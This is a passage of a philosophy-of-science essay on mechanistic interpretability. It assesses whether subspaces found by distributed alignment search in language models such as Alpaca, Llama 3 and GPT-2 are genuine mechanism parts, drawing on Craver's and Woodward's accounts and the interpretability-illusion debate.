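Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of stability in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

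Boundless DAS learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much of each rotated coordinate's value comes from the source. A learned boundary separates high-weight coordinates from low-weight ones, and training sharpens it until every weight can be rounded to 0 or 1. Where the search succeeded, a variable took up 5–10% of the hidden state, or about 200 to 400 of its 4,096 dimensions.

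The best-supported algorithms check the price against the bounds. An algorithm with one variable, "the price is above the lower bound", reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, and one with a variable for each bound reached 86%. An algorithm that computes the midpoint of the price range reached 70%, and one that stores the range itself reached 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the other two.

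Wu and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and changed the prompts. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 94% there and 95% on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. For the algorithm with two variables, IIA fell from 86% to 83% both when they put one of twenty irrelevant passages before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". With the new answer words, the losses were concentrated at the final token in the top layers, where the hidden state already carries the output word.

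These figures are the highest over all layers and token positions, so a variable could have moved without lowering them. But the pattern of scores across layers and positions also stayed much the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

A control experiment shows that the tests can detect an artefact. Wu and colleagues ran the search on the first layer of a network with the same architecture but random weights, which could not do the task. The best alignment still reached 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. It scored 0% on every robustness check and in a second network with different random weights.

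Alpaca's subspaces are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the training pairs, but it is less clear whether their boundaries are right. A 300-dimensional subspace would transfer just as well if only ten of its dimensions held the variable and later layers used nothing in the rest. The changes were also mild, since every prompt called for the same comparison.

### Predicting where a network goes wrong

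A harder test is whether a subspace's role in correct answers also helps explain wrong ones. If it does, the subspace appears in a second explanation, as Kalewold's account requires of a good part. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ran this test on five tasks with a version of Meta's language model Llama 3. They located the variables with DAS on ordinary prompts, then altered the prompts in ten ways that lowered accuracy, such as adding typos or changing the currency.

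In one task, the network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, and the variable is whether that name came first or second. To judge the network's answer to a new prompt, Huang and colleagues copied the variable's value from that prompt, the source, into several base prompts that the network had answered correctly. If the outputs changed as the algorithm predicts, they counted this as evidence that the new answer was correct.

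Each method's rating is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Changing the language of the names lowered accuracy on the task from 98% to 83%. In that setting, the swaps had a rating of 0.997, while the network's own confidence reached at most 0.767. The swaps gave the best predictions in eight of the ten altered settings.

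Some of this success may come from the method rather than the subspaces. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of linear classifier on both the located variables and background features. The located variables gave better predictions in seven of the ten altered settings, though sometimes by a small margin. So their location matters, but it does not explain the whole advantage.

Huang and colleagues also found representations in earlier layers that had high IIA but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the network computes these easily whether or not its final answer is correct. They would prefer whichever of two representations with similar IIA predicts errors better. That preference is sensible for predicting errors, but it is a doubtful test of whether a representation is a real part of the mechanism. A step that the network always carries out correctly cannot distinguish its right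 answers from its wrong ones, even if the step is essential.

### The same direction in another network

An experiment by Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, comes closest to meeting Glennan's requirement. They gave language models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by a question about it. An instruction specified whether to answer from the statement or from prior knowledge, and this choice of source is the causal variable.

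The researchers searched in a version of Llama 3.1 that they had trained further on this task. They first found that replacing the outputs of the attention components (which bring in information from other tokens) in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. They then learned a single direction in the hidden state after layer 16, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction.

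To test the direction, they removed the instruction and set the coordinate along the direction by hand, to 6 for an answer based on the statement and −6 for one based on prior knowledge. An example counted as correct only if both settings gave the right answer. Without the instruction the two prompts are identical, so a direction with no effect would give the same answer twice and score 0%. The learned direction scored 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction.

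They then used the same direction in related networks.

| Network | Result with the direction set by hand |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following model before training on the task | 73%, well above its score with written instructions |
| Base model, with ten worked examples in the prompt | Better than its score with written instructions, and better than the 83% above |
| Base model, without examples | 0% |
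| Base model, separately trained on the task | Relatively ineffective |

The first two results are strong evidence that training on the task did not create the direction, because the direction already had an effect in the networks the trained one was built from. Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model not having been trained to follow instructions. A direction with no effect would also produce 0%, but the success with worked examples supports their explanation.

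The last result limits the claim, because the direction does not carry over well to the separately trained base model, which has the same origin but different training. Minder and colleagues suppose that this model's weights are the furthest from those of the network they searched. If so, the direction may have been a part of the common ancestor that the different training moved or replaced. It may also have only ever been roughly right, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

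They found a direction with the same function in two other model families, Gemma 2 and Mistral. Each family has its own direction, which transfers only to related models because the axes of unrelated networks do not correspond. This is evidence that language models tend to develop such a part, but it does not help determine the part's boundary in any one model.

In the versions of Llama that followed the written instruction better, prompts with the two instructions were also farther apart along the direction (a correlation of 0.908). This result bears on whether the networks themselves use the direction, because it shows that ordinary prompts move the hidden state along it, as Craver's plausibility condition requires.

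### Searching again

We can measure whether two searches found the same subspace. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto two subspaces with k dimensions each. Their overlap is

trace(P₁P₂) / k,

where the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two lines it is the square of the cosine of the angle between them.

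Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/n. For sixteen dimensions out of 768, that is about 0.02, and for one direction out of 4,096 it is about 0.0002. An overlap of 0.5 would be far above chance in both cases, but two lines with that overlap are 45° apart. Above-chance overlap is therefore not enough to show that a search has recovered the same part.

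The original DAS experiments and those on Alpaca do not show whether different runs find the same subspace, because the researchers reported only the best of three runs each time. Reporting the best run is reasonable if the aim is to find a good alignment, since gradient descent can get stuck.

If the searches ended in different places with equally good scores, the boundary would be at least partly arbitrary. But agreement would not show that the boundary is right, as the conjunction network illustrates. Suppose we treat its final number, h1 + h2 − 1.8, as the log-odds of "true", and choose the line that minimises cross-entropy over the sixteen pairs. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, penalises a wrong answer more heavily the higher the probability assigned to it. The chosen line is at about 10°. Every search that reaches the minimum will return it, even though the first input lies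 at 20° and the line at 10° gets only fifteen of the sixteen swaps right.

The bias comes from the loss. Moving the line from 20° to 10° increases the network's confidence in the correct label for five of the eight pairs closest to the threshold, which lowers the loss more than the one error raises it. Repeating the search removes the effects of chance but not this bias, because every run uses the same loss. A loss that compared the sum after each swap with the sum the network computes on the corresponding real input would be lowest at 20°.

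### Agreement between methods

Different methods offer more protection if their biases differ. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares DAS with four other ways of choosing what to swap. One selects neurons, and another selects principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary most. A third selects features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few of many learned directions. The fourth and simplest swaps the whole hidden state.

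*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on this benchmark for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The table gives IIA for the language model Gemma 2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What is swapped | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer |
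|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 77% (93%) | 95% (97%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (84%) | 84% (99%) |
| Selected principal components | 52% (81%) | 57% (96%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51% (65%) | 73% (90%) |
| Whole hidden state | 44% (77%) | 61% (100%) |

DAS has the highest averages here, except for the carry digit in addition on Gemma 2, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the five overall. But these scores measure how well each swap works, and two methods can score equally well with different subspaces. At the best layer, every method scores at least 90% for the letter, and swapping the whole hidden state scores 100% because it carries over everything the source holds at that point. Testing whether the methods agree would require comparing the subspaces themselves, for instance by their overlap.

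Even then, the methods are less independent than they look. Principal components and autoencoder features are computed from the hidden states alone, without reference to an algorithm. But Mueller and colleagues choose among them, and among neurons, by training a selection to maximise IIA on the same kind of swaps that DAS uses. A mistaken algorithm or an unrepresentative set of pairs would therefore affect all of these methods. If they agreed, their agreement would be better evidence of which directions were available than of which ones belong to the variable.

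They also all assume linearity. Neurons, principal components, autoencoder features and the rows of a rotation matrix all correspond to directions in the hidden state. If a network stored a variable along a curve, each method could return only a linear approximation, and these approximations might coincide. Agreement among linear methods is therefore no evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, though it is evidence about which linear subspace is the right one, if there is one. A space of 4,096 dimensions has so many candidate directions that two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to find the same one by chance.

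Dropping the linearity assumption creates a different problem. In the shared task, one team added a nonlinear step to DAS, and average IIA on Llama 3.1 rose from 58% to 70% for a variable that holds a city's country. The linear subspace may have missed something the network uses. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network, and they ask for more controls. A higher score from a nonlinear method therefore doesn't show that the linear one was wrong.

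A more useful check on DAS is a method that is also linear but does not use interventions. The simplest takes the average hidden state over inputs where the variable has one value and subtracts the average over inputs where it has the other. In the conjunction network, if all four inputs are equally common, the difference for x1 points exactly along 20°. The method fails when x1 and x2 are correlated. If x2 equals x1 in three inputs out of four, the difference points along 47°, because it includes part of the effect of x2. The search that minimises cross-entropy over all sixteen pairs avoids this problem because it weights every combination of base and source equally, but its loss biases it towards 10°. On balanced inputs the two methods give different lines, so an investigator who compared them would know that at least one was wrong, which repeating the search would not reveal.

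## Separate manipulability

A subspace can keep its role across prompts and related networks even if every change to it disturbs something else. Craver's manipulability condition allows this, because it requires only that manipulating a part can change other things. Philosophers have three further ideas about how a part must respond to manipulation, and each requires different evidence about a subspace.

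### Modularity, near-decomposability and mutual manipulability

Woodward (2002) holds in *What Is a Mechanism?* that the parts of a mechanism are modular, meaning that it must be possible in principle to change the behaviour of one part without changing the behaviour of the others. A part's behaviour is the rule it follows, not its momentary state. Turning up a dimmer makes a lamp brighter, but changing how the lamp's brightness depends on the dimmer requires rewiring the lamp.

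For a subspace, one such rule describes how earlier layers set the hidden state's position along it, and another describes how later layers respond. In the conjunction network, two weights lead from the first input to the hidden neurons and two from the second. Doubling the first two weights doubles what the network writes along the line at 20° and changes nothing along the line at 110°. The two lines are therefore modular, even though each neuron mixes the inputs. The line at 14° is also modular, because a suitable change in the weights would double what the network writes along it and change nothing along the perpendicular line at 104°. The only difference is that this change involves all four weights instead of two. If modularity requires only that such a change be possible in principle, it excludes very few directions.

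Cartwright reports in *Modularity* that several authors, including Woodward, take all causal systems to be modular. She calls systems "epistemically convenient" when an experimenter can vary one cause and hold the rest fixed, because controlled experiments on them are easy. A trained network may not be convenient in this way.

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the members of each part interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside the part. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his argument for expecting such parts in nature. A watchmaker who assembles watches from finished modules loses much less work when something goes wrong than one who builds each watch as a single whole, and Simon thought that evolution favours modules for similar reasons. The argument gives little reason to expect modules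 in neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights together and a half-trained network keeps its progress when training pauses.

Testing for near-decomposability can detect arbitrary slices, which stability tests miss. In the clock example, copying the horizontal coordinate of one o'clock into seven o'clock moves the hour back by two, but copying it into eleven o'clock moves the hour forward by two. The effect of changing the horizontal coordinate depends on the vertical one, which is a reason to keep the two coordinates together.

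The same reasoning would wrongly merge the two variables of hierarchical equality, because flipping "x1 = x2" turns the answer from true to false or from false to true, depending on "x3 = x4". These variables are separate because the network computes each from its own pair of objects. On the clock, the hour alone fixes both coordinates. An investigator therefore has to measure interactions in how the network writes the variables as well as in how it reads them.

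Mutual manipulability, Craver's own test, relates a part to the whole instead of to its neighbours. For a subspace, the swap is the first half of the test, from part to whole. In the second half, from whole to part, we give the network a different input so that it does something else, and record whether the hidden state moves along the subspace. A direction fails the first half if later layers never read it, and the second if changing the input never moves the hidden state along it.

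### The objection from fat-handed interventions

The second half of Craver's test has drawn an objection because he took his notion of intervention from Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, an ideal intervention on X to test whether X affects Y may change Y only through X. For example, a researcher testing whether exercise lowers blood pressure must not also give participants blood pressure pills.

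A whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes. Making a worm crawl backwards, for example, means making its muscles move. Because the muscle movement is part of the crawling, the intervention does not change the muscles by first changing the crawling, and so it is not ideal.

An intervention is fat-handed if it changes variables other than its target. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that this fault is usually avoidable, and that it matters because the other variable might be the real cause. Here, however, no better experiment could avoid it. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, conclude that the original test is either absurd or empty, depending on its logical form.

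Craver and his co-authors answer by giving up the idea of acting on the whole. They treat the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, and count something as a part if it lies causally between the two. In their example, a roundworm reverses when someone taps its head, and the candidate part is a touch-sensitive neuron. They offer four jointly sufficient conditions, and the table shows how they apply to a subspace.

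| Condition | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | With the neuron silenced, a tap no longer makes the worm reverse | With the subspace held at its value for another input, the usual output does not appear |
| Stimulate the part | Exciting the neuron makes the worm reverse without a tap | Copying in the value from another input changes the output |
| Start the process | After a tap, the neuron fires while the worm reverses | After a change of input, the hidden state moves along the subspace and the output changes |
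| Match the values | The neuron's activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments | The copied value lies in the range that ordinary inputs produce |

The conditions are not necessary for being part of a mechanism. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect because the other compensates, yet both kidneys are parts of the mechanism that regulates the blood. Removing a part from a network with backup routes would give the same misleading result.

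Baumgartner and Casini object that such a test can never show that something is not a part. They also construct a case in which all four conditions hold although the candidate carries no influence from input to output. The case has two routes from input to output, one through the candidate, and a background condition with three settings. The input affects the candidate only in the third setting, and the candidate affects the output only in the first two. Each experiment succeeds if it is run in the right setting, but no single setting lets the input affect the output through the candidate. They propose keeping the background fixed, blocking the other route, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

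Their own theory defines parts using the fact behind the objection, that nobody can change a whole without changing its parts. Something is a part if it belongs to a smallest possible set of pieces, located within the whole, such that every cause of a change in the whole also changes at least one piece in the set. This must hold however many further causes investigators add to the analysis.

In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Gualtiero Piccinini questions whether this definition is coherent, because it relies on causes that reach the whole and the part by separate paths. He argues that pushing a cart full of groceries is one push, not one push on the cart and another on the groceries. Baumgartner and Casini count paths between variables, and on their view the paths differ because the variables differ. They and Piccinini disagree about how to describe the push, but not about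 its effect on the groceries.

### Swaps inside a layer

Most of this dispute does not arise when the mechanism is a neural network. The input, the hidden state and the output are distinct stages, and an experimenter changes the network's behavior by changing its input. The process version of the test therefore applies easily.

But this test adds almost nothing to interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A swap that changes the output is the stimulation experiment. If base and source exchange roles, the swap becomes the inhibition experiment, because the network then processes the old source with the subspace held at the old base's value. A swap can only have an effect if the two hidden states differ along the subspace, so a successful swap also shows that ordinary inputs move the hidden state along it. The values in these experiments match because the swap copies its value from a real run.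 In biology these are separate experiments that can disagree, whereas DAS performs nearly all of them at once. The line at 14° in the conjunction network passes this test, as it did when the only test was IIA.

The objection about background settings applies especially to swaps. In a swap, the source prompt determines what the network writes along the subspace, and the base prompt determines how later layers read it. Suppose a language model writes to a direction only in French prompts and reads it only in English ones. A swap from a French source into an English base could then change the output, although no single prompt sends information along that route. This risk is lower when the paired prompts differ only in the variable of interest, as in Minder and colleagues' pairs, which differed only in the instruction.

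Baumgartner and Casini's definition does not help with boundaries either. Any change in a hidden state changes at least one coordinate in every complete set. Every cause that works through the hidden layer of the conjunction network therefore changes at least one of the coordinates at 14° and 104°, and at least one of those at 20° and 110°. The final step depends on both coordinates in each pair, so neither pair contains a superfluous coordinate.

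Fat-handedness occurs here in two forms. Moving the hidden state along the line at 20° changes both neurons. This is unavoidable and harmless, because the position along the line consists of the neurons' values, and the neurons are not rival explanations of the effect. But moving the hidden state one unit along the line at 14° also moves it 0.99 units along the line at 20°, and these two lines are rival explanations. This is ordinary fat-handedness, and it is why a successful swap along one line is no evidence against the other.

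### Perpendicular directions can interfere

DAS with a rotation assigns variables to perpendicular subspaces, so a swap in one leaves the coordinates in the others unchanged. This does not prove that the variables are separate, because the geometry guarantees it for any network, regardless of how later layers use the hidden state.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and later layers read variable A along (1, 0) and variable B along (0.6, 0.8). The reading of B is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. Raising A's coordinate by 1 leaves the perpendicular coordinate, along (0, 1), unchanged, but it raises the reading of B by 0.6.

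The network may keep the two variables separate. If it writes each unit of A as (1, −0.75), the reading of A rises by 1 and the reading of B does not change, because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If it writes each unit of B as (0, 1.25), only the reading of B changes. Suppose the source exceeds the base by a units of A and b units of B. The table shows how the two readings change when an experimenter tries to transfer only A.

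| Intervention | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap along (1, 0) | a | 0.6a |
| Swap along (0.8, −0.6) | a − 0.6b | 0 |
| Measure the difference along (1, 0), then add that multiple of (1, −0.75) | a | 0 |

The first swap transfers A correctly but disturbs B. The second leaves B unchanged but transfers the wrong amount of A whenever B differs too. No swap along a single line does both, because only (1, 0) always transfers the right amount of A and only (0.8, −0.6) always leaves B unchanged. The last intervention succeeds because it measures along one direction and moves the activation along another, which a one-dimensional swap under a rotation cannot do. So when a swap disturbs a second variable, the cause may be the restriction to rotations rather than entanglement in the network.

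Such overlaps are probably common. A hidden state of 768 numbers can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more than 768 variables as directions in that state, some of the directions must overlap.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned the two columns of the table into a benchmark for language models. Its questions are about attributes of entities, such as a city's country, continent and language. If the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo, swapping the country should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language of Paris. The benchmark averages two scores, which measure how often the target attribute changes as it should and how often the other attributes stay the same. An intervention that does nothing gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so the baseline average is 50%.

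On Llama 2, the best method was a version of DAS trained on both demands at once. Ordinary DAS is trained only on the first, so its search is not penalized for disturbing other attributes.

A subspace can be correct and still score poorly for leaving other attributes alone. The model may compute a city's language partly from its country. Changing the country should then change the language, and a perfect score would show that the swap had missed the variable the network uses. Modularity allows one part to affect another, as long as the rule each part follows stays the same, but the benchmark treats the attributes as independent.

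### States the network does not reach by itself

Ordinary prompts about real cities don't put Paris in Japan, so a successful swap of this kind may leave the model in a state it never enters without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a hidden state divergent if it lies outside the natural range for the class the intervention targets. They ask how often interventions produce such states and when this matters.

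Divergence is hard to avoid. Copying the horizontal coordinate of three o'clock, (1, 0), into twelve o'clock, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the centre of the clock, where no hour lies. Grant and colleagues prove that swaps of coordinates always stay within the natural range only if every natural value of each coordinate occurs with every natural value of the others. Among ranges without holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The four hidden states of the conjunction network meet it in the coordinates at 20° and 110° because the inputs occur in all four combinations, but nothing guarantees it in most networks.

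To measure divergence in practice, Grant and colleagues collected hidden states from language models before and after three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping the subspaces that Boundless DAS finds in Alpaca's price comparison. They compared each set of altered states with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. The baseline was the distance between natural states and the natural states that the intervention was supposed to imitate. The distances for all three interventions exceeded the baseline. Grant and colleagues add that this alone does not invalidate any of the methods.

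#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it does not change what later layers compute. The final step of the conjunction network adds its two neurons, so adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other does not change the result. The input (1, 1) gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), and the network would give the same output for (5.60, −3.72), which is far from any state it reaches. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. These changes do not affect a claim about the sum, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know how much each neuron contributes to it.

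Pernicious divergence activates what the paper calls a hidden pathway, a piece of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. The smallest example has a hidden state of four numbers, followed by three units that stay at zero unless their weighted input is positive. The network chooses class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural hidden states, and those of class A activate only the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class B states makes the network classify both as A, so the intervention appears to succeed completely. But one of them becomes class A through the first unit and the other only through the third, which no natural input activates.

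Grant and colleagues check this by moving the second altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. The third unit becomes inactive and the network returns to class B, which they take as confirmation that divergence produced the effect. The check is less decisive than it looks, because both altered states have the same nearest mixture, the point halfway between the two natural class A states. The check would therefore also cancel the change that went through the first unit, which natural inputs do use.

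An intervention can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. An extended version of the example adds a number that carries context and a third class, C. The state that relied on the hidden pathway still gives class A when the context value is below 0.75, but it gives class C above 0.75, whereas a natural state gives class C only above 1. An experimenter who tested only low context values would count the intervention as a success. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null-space, but they concede that nobody can test every context.

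#### Keeping swaps close to natural states

The proposed remedy adds a term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the loss that the search minimises. For each swap, the experimenter works out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards, then averages natural hidden states in which the variables have those values. The new term penalises the distance between the swapped state and this average. Grant and colleagues added it to Boundless DAS on Alpaca's price comparison. When the term had a small weight, divergence fell without a drop in IIA.

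They also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces assigned to variables and replaces the usual loss. They tested it on a small network trained on artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and sixteen of noise. The new loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99% with both losses. It also did better when the researchers trained the alignment on one cluster of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 trained alignments, those with more divergence transferred less well, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer.

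In the conjunction network, the new loss favours the right line, which IIA could not do. Every swap along the line at 20° produces exactly the natural state it should. Along the line at 14°, swapping the first input from (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces a state about 0.15 away from the natural state for (1, 1).

The remedy has two limits that matter for finding parts. First, it needs natural states with the right combination of values. The existing data for the price comparison contained few of these, so the researchers generated a suitable prompt for each swap. There may be no such prompt for a model that has to place Paris in Japan while keeping everything else about the city. Second, the remedy takes the combination of values from the hypothesised algorithm, so it cannot correct a bad choice of variables. Grant and colleagues call the remedy a first step and note that less divergence does not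 guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

### Unnatural states in biology

Experimental biologists routinely create unnatural states by cutting nerves, deleting genes and stimulating cells with electrodes, and they have learned much of what they know about mechanisms this way. It is unclear why interpretability researchers should follow a stricter rule.

For some claims, an intervention need not leave the system in a natural state. A worm with a silenced neuron is in an unnatural state, but its failure to reverse is still good evidence that the neuron matters for reversing. To find out whether a direction affects later layers, an experimenter has to move the hidden state along it, even if no input ever does. A claim about what later layers would do in some state concerns a capacity, and one can test it in any state.

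A claim that the network computes its answers through a certain subspace is different. Biologists restrict such claims too, and Craver and colleagues introduced their matching condition to do so. Brushing the worm's head makes the touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation of the same neuron can kill it. Together, these results do not show that brushing the head kills the neuron, because brushing never produces such extreme firing. The same caution applies to the language model experiments that Grant and colleagues mention, which multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen.

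Swaps meet the matching condition too easily, since the copied coordinate always has a natural value even though its combination with the rest of the hidden state may be unnatural. Requiring the whole state to be natural would be too strict, because it would forbid harmless changes in the null-space. A better rule is that the swap must not activate any later unit that stays inactive on all natural inputs with the intended values. In the example with three units, this rule allows the change that went through the first unit and forbids the one that went through the third.

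Neuroscientists can seldom apply such a rule, because they record from only a small share of the cells in a brain. Researchers studying a neural network can record every unit on every run, so the practice in biology is a weaker excuse for not applying the rule than it may seem. In a large model, some unit will nearly always respond a little unusually, so the investigator has to choose how much deviation to allow. The clearest failures can be identified without a precise threshold. They include the interpretability illusions in which a swap works by pushing the hidden state along a direction that doesn't vary across ordinary inputs.

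## Directions that pass the intervention test by joining unrelated pieces

Three hidden neurons are enough to produce such an illusion. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state (h1, h2, h3) is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3, so h3 carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected because it holds x but does not affect the output. They call h2 dormant because the output depends on it, but it is zero for every input.

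### One line through two idle neurons

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 3. Their hidden states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of this difference along the line (1, 1, 0)/√2 is √2. A swap along that line therefore adds (1, 1, 0) to the base's hidden state. This gives (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3, the same output as swapping h3.

| Intervention on the base | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
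| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Swap h1 and h2 together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Set h1 and h2 to zero | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Remove only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

The swap along the joined line gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%. It changes h2 by half the difference in h1, and the weight of 2 doubles this to the full difference.

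The last two rows show how ablation, which removes something to see whether the network needs it, can mislead. Removing the whole plane of h1 and h2 leaves the output at 1. Removing only the joined line makes the output 0 for every x, just as removing h3 would. Someone who tried only the second ablation would conclude that the network depends on the joined line.

The plane contains a second line, (1, −1, 0)/√2, along which the input has the opposite effect. In coordinates along these two lines and h3, the network computes x − x + x. The first two terms cancel on every ordinary input. Intervening on only one of the lines stops them from cancelling, but they still cancel after an intervention on the whole plane.

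### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name.

Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that reads the hidden state and adds its output to it. The earlier work found that this MLP contributes little to the task. Its output has only 768 numbers, so changes in at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything later.

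DAS nevertheless found a direction among the MLP's neurons that seems to hold the position of the name. The table compares it with one that DAS found in the hidden state after layer 8. The first score is the fall in the log-odds of the original answer. At 100% the two names are equally likely on average, and a negative score means that the swap raised those log-odds.

| What is swapped | Fall in log-odds | Answers that flip |
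|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the ignored part takes away most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the hidden-state direction's. The hidden-state direction also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, whereas unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.03. The heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the hidden-state direction, so it is both written to and read from, as a genuine part should be.

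Overfitting does not explain the direction in the MLP, because it still worked when Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They argue that any MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it is likely to contain such a direction. The MLP's neurons respond to the hidden state, so some direction among them separates inputs by the feature. The MLP's output can point almost anywhere, so some direction among the neurons can imitate the feature's effect. These two directions can be combined into one even if the MLP has not been trained.

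They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could make the network output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, and the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction. They also showed that this kind of swap is closely related to a known method of editing facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact successfully in layers that do not seem to store it.

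### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that a faithful representation may also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Earlier layers determine where hidden states vary, and nothing forces that variation to avoid the ignored directions.

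They show this with h3 in the three-neuron network. The output step depends only on the component along the line (0, 2, 1), and the part of h3 that lies along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). If this part replaces h3 in the swap formula, only 20% of the effect remains. The test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2 would therefore count h3, the true carrier, as an illusion. The joined line keeps 40% of its effect under the same calculation, so the test would rank it above h3.

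The result depends on the arrow's length. Makelov and colleagues restore the arrow to length 1 before swapping, and then both h3 and the joined line keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues say that restoring the length would strengthen their point, but in this network it removes the loss they report. With or without this step, the test doesn't separate the true carrier from the joined line here, because the output step reads a single line and every remainder lies on it. Later layers read 768 dimensions of the MLP's activity, so the remainder there can lie in a direction along which ordinary inputs hardly change the activity. The counterexample therefore shows that the test is not valid in general, but it does not explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

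Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The network gets 91.6% of the sentences right, and they consider a search that finds a direction flipping 4.2% of the answers to have failed. Log-odds can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance when the probability of a name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. In their own searches, IIA rose from 11% at the input of layer 8 to 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer, while it stayed at 0% in the MLP's input and output. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that networks often spread a signal over several components, and that three components that each shifted the log-odds by half would together change the answer.

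The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was found by searching on a single pair of facts and then tested on that same pair. The algorithm it matched was therefore "return the source's answer", and any network that returns answers can be made to match that algorithm.

So the reply shows that overlap with ignored directions does not prove an artefact, and that IIA was a sufficient warning about this MLP. It does not show that a high IIA rules out an artefact, since the joined line in the small network scores 100%. Wu and colleagues accept that line as a second correct way to describe the network, because x − x + x is as good a description as x. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in their example, since a rotation exchanges the roles of h3 and the joined line. The weights do not single out h3 or the joined line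 either, since the network writes along (1, 0, 1) and reads along (0, 2, 1), and both directions differ from h3 and the joined line.

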